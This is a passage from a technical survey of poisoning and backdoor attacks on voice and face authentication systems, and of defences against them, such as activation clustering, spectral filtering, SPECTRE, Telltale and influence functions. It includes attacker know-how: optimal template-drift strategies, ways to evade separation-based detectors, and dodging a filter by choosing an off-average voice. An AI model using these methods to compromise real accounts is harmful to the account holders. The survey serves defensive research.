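The vote matters because a random pair often contains only one person's voice. In an account with five recordings from each of two people, a random pair has a 5/9 (56%) chance of containing both voices. A detector that sees only one pair can't reliably catch more than about that share, and Guardian's 45.8% is not far below that limit. If the attacker had replaced only one recording, 20% of random pairs would contain it, and most of the ten probabilities would look normal. Li and colleagues didn't test this case, though by the arithmetic above, the attacker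 would also gain little from it.

The reported recall (the share of attacked accounts caught) is based on few attacked accounts. If 5% of the 1,166 evaluation speakers were attacked, that is about 58 people, and the 95% confidence interval for the recall extends down to about 86%. A false-alarm rate of 5.7% is also high for a service where almost all new customers are honest.

### Noisy, similar and cloned voices

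Guardian's accuracy depends on the quality of the embeddings. With Deep Speaker trained on VoxCeleb, which is noisier than the audiobooks in LibriSpeech, it caught 83.1% of attacked accounts and flagged 13.5% of normal ones. It did better when nobody had poisoned the speaker network, catching 98.1% of attacked accounts and flagging 3.1% of normal ones on LibriSpeech. An unpoisoned network is the more likely case, since poisoning the training data adds little to the attack.

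Attackers of the same sex as the victim were no harder to catch than others. To find harder cases, Li and colleagues averaged the cosine similarities of all 45 pairs of recordings in an account and set a threshold that 95% of normal accounts pass. Guardian caught 27% of the attackers who were similar enough to the victim to pass this check. It caught about 60% of those who passed a different check, based on how tightly an account's embeddings cluster.

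Li and colleagues take these figures as evidence that Guardian is better than simple similarity checks, but they don't report how many attackers passed those checks. When half the recordings in an account are the attacker's, 25 of the 45 pairs contain one recording from each speaker. With the cosine similarities assumed earlier, the average would fall from 0.70 to 0.37, which a simple threshold should easily detect. If only a few attackers passed, Guardian would add little to a check that takes one line of code and no training.

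Guardian caught only 13.6% of accounts in which half the recordings were synthetic imitations of the owner. DeepSonar, a detector of synthetic speech, caught 93.9% of them but only 5% of the attacks that used a real person's voice, so a service would need both kinds of detector. An attacker gains less from cloned enrolment recordings, because they leave the voiceprint near the owner's voice and whoever logs in still has to play a clone.

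### Two later detectors

In 2024, Mohammadi and colleagues used 2,334 LibriSpeech speakers, chose 5% of the accounts as victims and replaced five of each victim's ten recordings. They shortened Guardian's network to a single block of convolutional layers and gave attacked accounts more weight in training. On individual pairs, their version had 92% recall, compared with 55% for Guardian's design. The comparison puts Guardian at a disadvantage, because they apparently trained it without the pooled accounts that had raised its recall from 26.6% to 95.2%.

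Combining the pairs to judge whole accounts lowered the recall of Mohammadi and colleagues' versions to 68–70%, against 36–48% for Guardian's design. In Li and colleagues' experiments, combining the pairs had the opposite effect. The reported accuracy and F1 score (which combines recall with the share of flagged accounts that were attacked) also don't fit a test in which 5% of accounts were attacked. They imply a share of around 40%, probably because Mohammadi and colleagues had balanced the data with synthetic examples. At that share, about 13% of normal accounts would have been flagged.

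Mohammadi and colleagues also varied the number of attackers. When 0.1% of the speakers were attackers, or about two people, the detector caught 99% of the attacked accounts. With 5% or 10%, it caught 68%. The researchers reasonably regard a small number of attackers as more realistic, but the same two voices then appear in over a hundred victims' accounts. The detector can learn to recognise those voices in training, and a real service won't have recordings of its future attackers, so the 68% result is a safer guide to how well the detector would work in practice.

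The same group's next paper, *Mitigating Backdoor Triggered and Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks in Voice Authentication Systems* (Mohammadi, Sood and colleagues, 2025), reports much better figures. Its method pairs the recordings systematically, so that every recording appears in at least one pair, and takes a majority vote for each account. Recall was 95% on LibriSpeech and 94% on VoxCeleb, but 24% and 32% of the alarms were false. The VoxCeleb test had only 204 accounts. If 5% of these were attacked, recall would be measured on ten accounts and could not be 94%, so these figures probably describe pairs of recordings instead of accounts.

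The attacks in Guardian and in Mohammadi and colleagues' paper both target about 5% of accounts and replace half of the recordings in each. Mohammadi and colleagues criticise Guardian for assuming that up to 50% of the training data is compromised, against 5% in their own attack, but this compares the share of recordings replaced in one victim's account with the share of all accounts attacked.

### Moving a voiceprint one login at a time

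Updating the voiceprint after successful logins can go wrong even without an attacker. In *Hybrid Template Update System for Unimodal Biometric Systems*, Giot, Rosenberger and Dorizzi (2012) point out that a stored reference drifts if the system adds too many impostors' samples, and fails to keep up with changes in the real user if it skips too many genuine ones. They studied typing rhythm, which changes a lot over time, and proposed keeping several references per user.

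An attacker can cause the drift on purpose. Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, in *Poisoning Adaptive Biometric Systems*, analysed this for faces in 2012. Their system stores the average v of n images and updates it with each confidently accepted image x:

new v = v + (x − v)/n

Let L be the distance from v to the attacker's own average, and d the greatest distance at which the system still accepts an update. The best strategy is to submit a sample at distance d in the attacker's direction every time, which moves v by d/n. If n stays fixed, the attacker needs n · L/d updates to replace the victim completely. If n grows by one with each update, later samples count for less. The steps d/n + d/(n + 1) + … then add up to L only after about

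n · (exp(L/d) − 1)

updates. With n = 10 and L = 2d, that is 64 updates instead of 20. A fixed n lets the system follow an ageing face faster, and lets an attacker take it over faster.

With a fixed n of 10, most of the 1,560 attacks in the experiment replaced the victim completely after 10 to 20 updates. The attackers could log in long before that, as their acceptance rate rose from about 1% to 10–20% after five updates and to near 50% for most victims after ten. Victims noticed nothing at five updates, but by ten many were having trouble logging in. These attackers knew the victim's stored average and could submit repeated samples without a genuine login in between. In *Pattern Recognition Systems under Attack*, Roli, Biggio and Fumera (2013) give one example where the attacker had only a similar photograph, such as one might find on a social network. The attack still worked but took more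 attempts. Storing several references per user reduces the owner's lockouts but doesn't stop the attack. Biggio, Didaci and colleagues (2013) also carried it out against systems of that kind in *Poisoning attacks to compromise face templates*.

Lovisotto and colleagues made the attack more realistic. Their attacker has only one photograph of the victim and must stand in front of the camera. The attacker wears glasses with printed colours that shift the face's embedding part of the way towards the victim's. After each accepted attempt, the next pair can shift the embedding less, until the attacker needs no glasses. The researchers simulated 1,000 attacker–victim pairs on three modern face networks, with ten images per person at enrolment. They counted an attack as successful if the system accepted more than half of the attacker's pictures without glasses. The ranges in the table cover the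 three networks.

| What the system compares a login with | After 1 update | After 3 updates | After 10 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of stored samples | 1–4% | 9–20% | 77–97% |
| Closest stored sample | 38–61% | 93–98% | 95–100% |
| Boundary fitted to the stored samples | 6–9% | 35–54% | 81–94% |

As in the enrolment calculation, averaging samples slows the attacker, and matching the closest sample is the weakest design. Fitting a separate classifier to each user is also risky, since Garofalo, Rimmer and colleagues undermined one with a single crafted image in *Fishy Faces*. In Lovisotto and colleagues' tests, the owner could log in almost as easily as before the attack because the system never discarded old samples.

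These figures assume that the attacker has the face network itself. With a substitute network, success fell to around 15%, mainly because the system never accepted the crafted images. Both lines of work are on faces, and voice may be easier to attack in one respect, because a caller can play processed audio straight into the line, with no camera or printed glasses in between. But a caller who can already produce audio that passes as the victim doesn't need to poison anything to get in once. Poisoning is useful for getting in later with an ordinary voice, which a detector of synthetic speech would not flag.

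### Watching the direction of updates

Poisoned updates all pull the template towards the same person. Lovisotto and colleagues' detector therefore compares the directions of consecutive updates. For an update xᵢ, it computes Δᵢ = v − xᵢ and raises an alarm if

cos(Δᵢ, Δᵢ₊₁)

is above a threshold. They compared poisoned sequences with over a million genuine updates in which people had aged, grown beards, turned their heads or put on glasses. The equal error rate was between 5.4% and 7.9%, depending on the network. It rose to between 11% and 15% for people wearing glasses, because sunglasses in particular shift every picture in the same direction.

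The detector reportedly caught over 99% of attacks at the second injected sample, when the system still accepted less than 6% of the attacker's ordinary pictures. A single comparison that misses 5–8% of poisoned pairs would catch only 92–95%, so the higher figure is presumably based on more than one comparison per attack.

For speech, a new phone or a lasting change in the voice might have the same effect as sunglasses, but nobody working on this has measured it. The detector also relies on poisoned samples arriving one after another. If the owner uses the account daily, genuine updates would fall between those of a patient attacker, and comparing only neighbouring updates would miss the pattern. Comparing each update with all recent ones would be a sensible extension.

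*Adversarial biometric recognition*, by Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, proposed an older method that draws a sphere around the current template. If a series of updates quickly moves the average outside the sphere, the system discards them and restores the earlier average. Lovisotto and colleagues object that genuine changes can have the same effect, since pictures of one man with a moustache formed a separate cluster.

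### Defences that protect only the voiceprint

The most direct defence is to control how recordings reach the system. A bank can enrol customers in a branch, or in an app after they have logged in by other means. Encrypting the connection helps, but Li and colleagues note that attackers can trick users into accepting a false certificate. Encryption also can't stop sound that enters through the microphone, such as the ultrasound in a 2024 enrolment attack listed by Mohammadi and colleagues. For updates, Lovisotto and colleagues cite Windows Hello as an example, which asks for a PIN or password before it changes the template.

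Checking that the enrolment recordings match each other takes little compute, and a service could start with their average cosine similarity before training a detector like Guardian. These checks don't help if the attacker replaces all the recordings, because the replacements match each other. The real owner then can't log in and will probably complain, which makes this attack easier to notice, but the complaint may come too late.

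Limiting how far updates can move a voiceprint from the original can guarantee that the system rejects a stranger's ordinary voice. The angle between a recording and the current voiceprint is at least the recording's angle to the original voiceprint minus the angle the voiceprint has moved. Suppose the threshold is a cosine of 0.5, which is 60 degrees, and a stranger's recordings have a cosine of 0.1 with the original voiceprint, which is 84 degrees. Updates must turn the voiceprint by at least 24 degrees before the stranger can get in. A system that never lets it move more than 20 degrees from the original (a cosine of 0.94) therefore rejects this person's ordinary voice, however many poisoned recordings it accepts.

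Requiring a higher score for updates protects much less than limiting the voiceprint's total movement. If each accepted recording gets a tenth of the weight, an ideal attacker needs about five updates to turn the voiceprint by 24 degrees when the required score is 0.5, and about six when it is 0.7. However, the limit on total movement forces a user whose voice changes by more than 20 degrees to enrol again. It also protects less when the attacker sounds like the user. Two voices with a cosine of 0.4 are 66 degrees apart, which leaves only six degrees of safe movement.

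None of these measures would remove a backdoor from the network, and cleaning the training set wouldn't repair a poisoned voiceprint. The voiceprint is far easier to repair because the service can delete it and ask the customer to enrol again over a trusted channel, without retraining the network or affecting any other account.

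## Detecting poison from the model's internal representations

Removing a backdoor from a network usually starts with finding the training recordings that caused it, but a million utterances are too many to check by ear. The best-known detection methods train a network on the suspect data, then pass every training sample through it and examine the sample's *representation*, the list of numbers that an inner layer produces. In a speaker network, the embedding is one such representation.

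These methods assume latent separability, meaning that clean and poisoned samples with the same label form separate groups in the model's representations. Where this holds, a developer can delete the poisoned group and retrain the model. Most of the evidence for this assumption comes from image classifiers with a few labels and thousands of samples per label, whereas VoxCeleb2 has 5,994 speakers with about 180 utterances each.

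### Why the groups should separate

Suppose an attacker adds a trigger to recordings of speaker A and labels them as speaker B. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) gives two explanations for why a network represents such poisoned recordings differently from genuine recordings of B. The paper studied images, but both explanations apply equally to this case. The poisoned recordings still contain A's voice, so the network has to learn a signal for the trigger strong enough to outweigh the voice, and only poisoned samples have that signal. The network may also learn two almost unrelated rules for B, one based on the voice and one on the trigger, and then nothing makes it represent the two kinds of recording alike.

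*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho et al., 2018) adds that a backdoored network must still tell A from B on ordinary inputs. Poisoned samples resemble A, so their representations should stay near A's.

All three explanations depend on the poisoned samples being mislabeled. In a clean-label attack, the recording contains B's own voice, so the poisoned and clean samples have much more in common.

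### Activation clustering

Chen and colleagues' method has four steps:

1. Train on the untrusted data and record the output of the last hidden layer for every training sample.
2. Sort the outputs by label and compress each one to ten numbers.
3. Split each label's samples into two groups with k-means, an algorithm that places two centres so that the samples lie as close as possible to the nearer one.
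4. Decide whether either group is poison.

The last step is necessary because k-means always produces two groups, even from clean data, as *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) also points out. Chen and colleagues tried three ways of deciding whether a class is poisoned. Comparing the sizes of the two groups takes the least computation. Clean classes split roughly in half, or 70/30 at worst, while a class with 15% poison usually split 85/15. Another way is to use the silhouette score, which measures how distinct the two groups are. The scores overlapped, ranging from 0.07 to 0.11 for clean classes and from 0.09 to 0.33 for poisoned ones.

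The most reliable way to test whether a suspicious group was poisoned was to train a new network without it and have that network classify it. The network mostly gave clean samples their training label and poisoned samples the label of the class they came from. The ratio of samples given their training label to samples given the label of the likely source class was at least 3.5 for clean groups and at most 0.13 for poisoned ones.

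When 10% of the images in every class of handwritten digits were poisoned, clustering the model's internal representations sorted nearly 100% of images correctly as poisoned or clean. Clustering the raw pixels sorted only 58.6% correctly, so training makes the poison visible. The method also worked when the researchers merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with images of three other digits.

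That last result is only partly reassuring for speech. A speaker in VoxCeleb2 appears in about 24 videos, each with its own room and microphone, and one odd video might contribute eight of the speaker's 180 utterances. K-means could split off that video, and a size test would flag it as poison. The merged digits formed three large groups, so they don't test this case. Retraining would show whether the smaller group is poison, but leaving out every speaker's smaller group could remove a large part of the dataset.

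False alarms also occur on images. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that many clean sets of images had higher silhouette scores than sets containing triggered images, which shows that a high score can come from clean data. Because the triggers exploited weaknesses that networks had learned from ordinary data, the result is weak evidence of how well the method catches poison.

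### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, replace the clustering with a score for each sample. For the n samples with one label, let r₁ … rₙ be their representations and r̄ the average. The method finds the direction v in which the centred representations rᵢ − r̄ vary most, and gives each sample the score

τᵢ = ((rᵢ − r̄) · v)²

The method then removes the samples with the highest scores and retrains the network from scratch. The developer must supply an upper limit on the number of poisoned samples per label, and the method removes 1.5 times that number from every label, poisoned or not.

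The tests used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 5,000 training images for each of ten labels. Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 mislabelled images, each with a small mark, to one label. Before filtering, the network gave the attacker's label to between 74% and 99.9% of marked test images. Filtering removed all or nearly all of the poison in most runs, and after retraining the rate was within one percentage point of a clean network's. In the worst run in the main results, 57 of 250 poisoned images remained after filtering, too few to keep the backdoor working.

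Poisoned cars labeled "pets" could still be detected when that label combined cats and dogs. As with the merged digits, though, the natural groups (here, cats and dogs) were large.

### How far apart the groups must be

Let μ_D and μ_W be the average representations of the clean and poisoned samples under one label, and ε the poisoned share of that label. Let σ² be the greatest variance that either group has in any single direction. Tran and colleagues show that their score separates the groups if

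‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

Separation here means that there is a cutoff with less than a fraction ε of the clean samples above it and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned samples below it.

The condition follows from how poison changes the variance. Mixing two groups adds variance along the line between their averages, and the amount is

ε(1 − ε) · ‖μ_D − μ_W‖²

If the added variance is much larger than σ², the direction of greatest variance v points roughly from the clean group to the poisoned one, and the poisoned samples get the highest scores. If it is smaller, v may follow some natural difference among the clean samples. Halving ε roughly halves the added variance, so the groups have to be farther apart to compensate.

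The printed proof omits a small term. With that term restored, the same argument supports the constant 6 when the poisoned share is up to about 5%, and larger shares need a larger constant. The correction makes little practical difference, and Tran and colleagues describe their constants as somewhat arbitrary.

| Poisoned utterances among 180 | Share of the label | Required gap between averages |
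|---|---|---|
| 18 | 10% | 7.7σ |
| 9 | 5% | 11.0σ |
| 5 | 2.8% | 14.7σ |
| 2 | 1.1% | 23.2σ |
| 1 | 0.6% | 32.9σ |

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may work with smaller gaps. It also describes idealised groups with unlimited samples. For real data, the proof requires on the order of d · log(n)/ε samples, where d is the length of the representation. With 256 numbers per embedding and five poisoned utterances among 180, that is about 48,000 utterances before multiplying by an unknown constant, far more than any one speaker has in a web-collected dataset.

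### Five poisoned utterances among 180

The cosines used earlier for enrolment (0.7 for the same person, 0.1 for different people) give a rough idea of what to expect in practice. If embeddings have length 1, the natural variance of a speaker's recordings, summed over all directions, is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3.

Now let five of the 180 recordings come from one other person. The squared gap between the averages is

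0.7 + 0.7 − 2 · 0.1 = 1.2

and the poison adds a variance of 0.027 · 1.2 = 0.032. The direction of greatest variance should point at the poison as long as no natural difference accounts for more than about 11% of the speaker's own variance. The proven condition is much stricter and allows only 1.9%.

These figures don't include the effect of training, which pulls the representations of the poisoned recordings towards those of the speaker on the label. If training raises their cosine with that speaker's recordings from 0.1 to 0.5, the squared gap falls to 0.4 and the added variance to 0.011. A natural difference that accounts for 4% of the variance could then hide the poison.

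One unusual video could add more variance than the five poisoned recordings. Eight recordings from the same video, with a cosine of 0.9 to each other, would do so if their cosine with the speaker's other recordings were below 0.42 before training had moved the poison, or below 0.67 afterwards. The assumed normal value is 0.7, so almost any video with a distinctive sound would be enough. The filter would then remove seven or eight recordings, all from the harmless video, and leave the poison in place.

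The filter would delete about 45,000 utterances, or 4% of the set, if it were applied to all of VoxCeleb2 with the same limit. A developer could do without that many, but they would include the whispered speech, shouting and recordings from poor telephone lines that help a network recognise people in difficult conditions.

Choosing a different layer might help. Chen and colleagues got their best results from the last hidden layer, while Tran and colleagues removed the most poison using a slightly earlier one. Speaker networks learn to discard everything except the voice by the time they produce the embedding, so an earlier layer may preserve more of the trigger, but it would also preserve more information about the room and the microphone.

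### Correcting for natural variation

Images show the same weakness at almost the same share of poison. In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) added varying numbers of images with one altered pixel to a CIFAR-10 label. The spectral filter worked with 512 or more but failed between 64 and 256, or 1.3% to 5% of the label's images. In that range, it could even strengthen the attack by removing clean images and leaving the poison. Without any filter, the attack succeeded 63% of the time with 125 poisoned images.

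SPECTRE estimates what the clean data looks like and rescales the representations accordingly:

1. It projects the representations onto the k directions in which they vary most.
2. It estimates the mean μ̂ and covariance Σ̂ of the clean samples with a robust method, designed so that a small share of bad samples can't distort the result much. (The covariance records how much the data varies in each direction.)
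3. It replaces each representation r by Σ̂^(−1/2)(r − μ̂). Clean data now varies by about the same amount in every direction, so poison stands out even in a direction where clean samples hardly vary.
4. It scores the samples, removes the highest scores and retrains.

The score has to suit different kinds of poison. A sample's squared length counts all directions equally and works when the poison is spread over many of them. The squared projection on the direction of greatest variance works when the poison lies along one line. SPECTRE uses a weighted mixture that emphasises directions with unusually high variance. The table shows how many poisoned images remained after filtering with each score. In two of the attacks, the attacker split the poisoned images into groups and altered a different pixel in each group.

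| Poisoned images added to 5,000 clean ones | Squared length | One direction | SPECTRE's mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500, one pixel | 3 | 118 | 0 |
| 250, two pixels | 69 | 97 | 30 |
| 62, three pixels | 22 | 5 | 5 |

Speaker datasets again have too little data. The accuracy guarantee for the robust estimate needs on the order of d²/ε² samples, which is 85 million for d = 256 and five poisoned utterances in 180. CIFAR-10 is also too small to meet this requirement, so Hayase and colleagues reduce the number of dimensions first, but they had 5,000 samples per label. They also found that the number of directions kept, k, is critical, since too few may leave out the poison and too many can spoil the estimate.

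With a speaker dataset, a developer could avoid this problem by subtracting each speaker's average and estimating a single covariance from all 1.09 million utterances. This assumes that rooms, microphones and moods change different voices in similar ways. Poison under a few labels would hardly affect the estimate, but poison under every label would, and the rescaling could then shrink the signal the developer is looking for.

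SPECTRE has had mixed results outside its original tests. *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* justifies this kind of filter theoretically in a simplified setting. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tests SPECTRE on small synthetic training sets, where it separated the poison on one image dataset but was at most 50% accurate on another.

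### Too much poison under one label, or too little

Poison that makes up 1% of a dataset is about a tenth of the label it targets when there are ten labels, but it can be many times larger than the label's clean data when there are thousands. Fortier and colleagues gave one target speaker's label to 1,062 altered segments, while an average speaker in their training set had only 21, so about 98% of the segments under such a label would be poison. In the *GDBack* experiments, the poison assigned to one of 251 speakers made up 5% of the data, more than twelve times as much as a typical speaker's own recordings.

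Activation clustering might separate the two groups perfectly in these cases, but its size test would label the clean recordings as poison. Tran and colleagues' analysis also assumes that poison makes up a minority of the data. A developer could spot these attacks more easily by counting each speaker's recordings, since one speaker would have many times more than any other.

Attacks that use every speaker's label can add many poisoned recordings overall but only a few to each label. Five recordings under each of VoxCeleb2's 5,994 labels total about 30,000, or 2.8% of the dataset, but no single label looks very unusual. SPECTRE's procedure starts by identifying a single targeted label, which this kind of attack doesn't have.

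If such an attack uses the same trigger everywhere, the odd recordings of different speakers should resemble each other. Methods that examine one label at a time do not use this similarity. A developer could compare the few highest-scoring recordings from each speaker with those from other speakers. Harmless oddities such as a noisy room would usually differ between speakers, though telephone speech or laughter might also form groups. This comparison would be worth testing on VoxCeleb2, where the detection methods described here have been tested little or not at all.

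### Attacks that remove the separation

In 2018, Chen and colleagues saw no obvious way for an attacker to evade activation clustering without controlling the training. The attacker would have to make poisoned samples resemble the target class in the activations of a network that had not been trained yet.

The clean-label attack in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) largely evaded the spectral filter. The paper placed 100 poisoned images among 800 and ran the filter with the poisoned class already identified. The filter flagged 135 images, but for most pairs of classes none of them was poisoned. In its best result, it found almost half of the poisoned images.

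Qi and colleagues then designed dirty-label attacks to remove the separation, again by changing only the data. The attacker leaves the correct label on some of the triggered samples, so the trigger alone no longer predicts the target label. The network has to combine the trigger with the rest of the image, which brings the poisoned and clean representations closer together. The attacker also puts weaker, more varied triggers in the training data and uses a stronger trigger in the later attack. The variety scatters the poisoned samples, and the stronger trigger makes up for the weaker association.

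Qi and colleagues confirm that separation occurs with many existing attacks, so the assumption is reasonable for attackers who don't try to avoid separation. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that every detection method must assume something about the data or the attack, and an attacker who knows the assumption can try to break it.

Evading detection weakens the attack, however. *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reproduced one of Qi and colleagues' attacks with 0.3% poison and another 0.3% of correctly labelled triggered images. The attack succeeded 73.8% of the time, compared with 99.4% for a plain trigger at a poison rate of 1%. A weaker trigger could be a greater disadvantage in speaker verification, where many attacks already struggle to match a stranger's voiceprint, but nobody appears to have measured this.

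### Following the loss over training

Gao and colleagues responded to such attacks with Telltale, a detector that records each sample's training loss after every pass through the data instead of examining representations. Even if a poisoned sample's representation ends up among those of clean samples, the network may have learned the sample at a different pace or with different fluctuations in loss.

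Telltale discards the early part of each record, before the network has settled, because clean and poisoned samples differ more clearly afterwards. A small network compresses the rest to suppress noise. A Fourier transform then describes the record as a sum of slow and fast oscillations, which separates clean from poisoned samples better than the raw losses do. Finally, the clustering algorithm DBSCAN groups samples that lie close together and treats isolated ones as outliers. DBSCAN doesn't require the number of groups to be set in advance, unlike k-means, which flagged 51% of the samples in a test on clean data.

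The next table compares Telltale with two detectors from 2023, ASSET and CT, on CIFAR-10. Both need trusted clean data and train the network in a special way to make poison easier to detect.

| Detector | Poison found in Qi and colleagues' attack | Clean images flagged during that attack | Clean images flagged with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASSET | 65.3% | 24.6% | 37.0% |
| CT | 93.5% | 4.9% | 6.6% |
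| Telltale | 95.3% | 2.0% | 1.2% |

The attack in the table was designed to defeat methods that examine representations. Telltale's success is good evidence that poison can still be detected when its representations aren't separated from those of clean samples, but it doesn't show how well Telltale would work against an attacker who tried to imitate the losses of clean samples.

Some of the poison that Telltale misses is harmless. With two faint image triggers, it missed 81 poisoned images, but the finished network gave only 32 of them the attacker's label.

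Gao and colleagues also tested Telltale on two audio datasets:

- **Spoken commands.** The training set had 6,400 recordings of eight words, and the trigger was a cough mixed into 3% of them. Telltale found 97.3% of the poison and flagged 0.13% of the clean recordings.
- **Spoken digits.** The training set had 25,000 recordings of the digits 0 to 9 by 60 speakers, and the trigger was a short noise in 1% of them. Telltale found 94.7% of the poison and flagged 0.27% of the clean recordings.

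The digit result is slightly below the 95.52% minimum that the abstract gives for all experiments, and the false alarms in the table exceed the stated maximum of 0.61%. The figures are still strong, but both audio tasks involve recognising a word from a short list, with hundreds or thousands of recordings per label. The results don't show how well detection works with thousands of speakers.

Applying the method to speakers looks feasible. Storing one loss per utterance for 30 passes through VoxCeleb2 takes only 33 million numbers. If the false-alarm rate on clean data stayed at 1.2%, the developer would lose about 13,500 good utterances, fewer than Qin and colleagues removed to correct accidental errors. The losses must be comparable across passes, though. The GE2E loss depends on which other recordings are in the batch, and it also changes with random noise and echo, so the developer should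 probably compute it separately on unaltered recordings.

Loss records might even help detect attacks that use every speaker's label. A voice that appears equally often under all 5,994 labels has an average classification loss of at least 8.7, by the earlier bound of log K, while most ordinary recordings should end training with a far lower loss. A network could still memorise individual poisoned recordings, which would lower their loss, and recordings with accidental label errors would also have a high loss, so a developer would have to listen to some of the suspect recordings.

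### Detection tests on speaker verification

Guo and colleagues tested activation clustering on two backdoors for speaker verification. The cluster attack uses one tone per group of similar voices, and their own attack, MasterKey, uses a single near-average voice. The table shows the share of poisoned samples that activation clustering found at each poison rate.

| Attack | 15% poison | 10% poison | 5% poison | 2% poison |
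|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster attack | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| MasterKey | 28% | 22% | 11% | 8% |

Guo and colleagues don't report how many clean samples the method flagged. Picking 28% of all recordings at random would also find 28% of the poison, so the results for MasterKey may be no better than chance. A developer would also need to know the false-alarm rate before relying on the perfect scores for the cluster attack.

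A pure tone sounds nothing like speech, and even an unpoisoned network places the tones together, away from the speakers. The embedding of MasterKey's voice, however, lies among those of real people, so it doesn't form a separate group in the dataset as a whole.

An average voice still differs from the voice in any one speaker's own recordings, though. On the networks that Stan measured, its average cosine similarity with individual speakers would be at most about 0.44, well below the similarity between recordings of one person. Activation clustering might therefore catch more of MasterKey's poison on a network that separates speakers well. Voices seem to be crowded together in Guo and colleagues' networks, which would make the attack easier and the poison harder to detect.

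Another proposed filter relies on the fact that MasterKey's poisoned recordings lie close to the dataset's average embedding. The developer calculates this average with a clean pretrained network and removes every recording that is too close to it. In a test on 50 poisoned utterances and 2,500 normal ones from 50 speakers, the filter removed all the poisoned utterances and none of the normal ones.

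This check is useful for MasterKey, but it is weak evidence about other attacks. Guo and colleagues knew where the poison would be because they had planted it, and they report the result for a threshold of 0.1 on the same data that shows the gap between the two groups. The filter would not remove the tones used in the cluster attack, which are far from average speech. Activation clustering caught those tones but missed most of MasterKey's poison. A dataset collected from the web could contain both kinds of poison. In *Protecting Against Simultaneous Data Poisoning Attacks*, Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) criticise the usual practice of testing defences against one attack at a time, and show that several backdoors can coexist in one model with little loss of accuracy.

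An attacker who knew about the filter could also choose a voice slightly away from the average. By the earlier formula, a voice 30 degrees from the average direction keeps 87% of the best possible average similarity to the speakers. The attack would match fewer people, but the voice would be outside a threshold of 0.1, so the filter would not detect it.

The filter raised no false alarms on 2,500 normal utterances, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.12%, or 1,300 utterances in VoxCeleb2. Those false alarms would come from people with average voices. A more informative test would set the threshold on one dataset and apply it to another, with poison from attacks that the filter's designers had not seen.

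## Tracing a wrong decision back to training samples with influence estimates

If a stranger gets into a customer's account by voice and the bank still has the recording of the login, the developer of the speaker model can look for the training samples that made the model accept it. Most methods for this estimate each sample's *influence*, which is how much the model's output would change if the developer removed that sample and retrained the model. Influence estimates require a wrong decision to start from, but unlike clustering and spectral filters, they don't require the poisoned samples to form a separate group in the model's representations.

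Removing the utterances in VoxCeleb2 one at a time would take 1.09 million training runs, so researchers use approximations based on a single run.

### The influence function

In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) adapted a technique from statistics to neural networks. They give the loss of a training sample z a small extra weight ε, instead of removing the sample, and calculate how the network's parameters θ would change.

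Ideally, training ends at weights where the average loss is lowest, so the gradient of the average loss is zero there. The extra weight on z adds a push of ε∇L(z), where ∇L(z) is the gradient of z's own loss. The weights move until the resistance of the other samples balances the push. For a small move Δ, the resistance is HΔ, where H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Setting HΔ + ε∇L(z) to zero gives

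Δ = −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The loss on a test recording then changes by ∇L(test)ᵀΔ. Per unit of ε, this is

influence of z = −∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on the training sample, which is large when the network fits that sample badly. H⁻¹ converts this gradient into a change in the weights, which is large in directions that have little effect on the loss for the other samples. ∇L(test) measures how much the decision under investigation depends on that change. H⁻¹ should increase the influence estimates for samples with a trigger, because clean recordings contain nothing like the trigger and their loss barely changes when the weights that detect it change.

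Removing a sample z from a training set of n samples corresponds to ε = −1/n. To trace an error, the developer computes the test loss with the model's wrong answer as the label. The samples with the most negative influence supported the error, since removing them would make the wrong answer less likely.

The inverse Hessian is the most computationally demanding part of an influence estimate. A network with ten million weights has a Hessian with 10¹⁴ entries, which would fill about 400 terabytes, and inverting it would take on the order of 10²¹ operations. Koh and Liang therefore never construct the full matrix. They approximate the product H⁻¹∇L(test) once for each test recording, using many steps that each need little computation, and then multiply the result by each training sample's gradient.

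The influence estimates closely matched the results of actual retraining for a linear classifier of handwritten digits. For a network with only 2,616 weights, the correlation was 0.86. The estimates were also used to trace errors in a model that predicts which diabetic patients will return to hospital. Of the 24 children in the training data, only four had been kept, three of whom had returned, and the model then misjudged many other children. For one of these errors, the four children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential of the 20,000 patients. The model's coefficients didn't reveal the cause, because 14 other features had larger coefficients than the feature for being a child.

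### Removing one recording from an average

Leave-one-out influence is easy to calculate by hand for an average. Let m be the average of n embeddings. Without the embedding x, the sum is nm − x and the number of samples is n − 1, so the average moves by

(nm − x)/(n − 1) − m = (m − x)/(n − 1)

The average m is also the value of θ that minimises the sum of ½‖x − θ‖² over the n samples. Each term has gradient θ − x and the identity matrix as its Hessian, so the influence formula predicts that removing a sample x moves the average by (m − x)/n. This estimate is 10% too small for ten samples and almost exact for a million.

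In this example, ten recordings are labelled as one speaker, and one coordinate of their embeddings is 0 for every clean recording and 1 for every poisoned one. The table shows how far the average of this coordinate moves after each removal.

| Poisoned recordings out of ten | Remove one poisoned | Remove one clean | Remove all poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
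| 5 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.70 |

When one of ten recordings is poisoned, it has nine times the influence of a clean one. When five are poisoned, all ten have the same influence. Removing those five together would move the average by 0.50, but their separate effects add up to only 0.28, because each is calculated with the other four still in place. When seven are poisoned, the clean recordings have more influence than the poisoned ones, so they look like the outliers.

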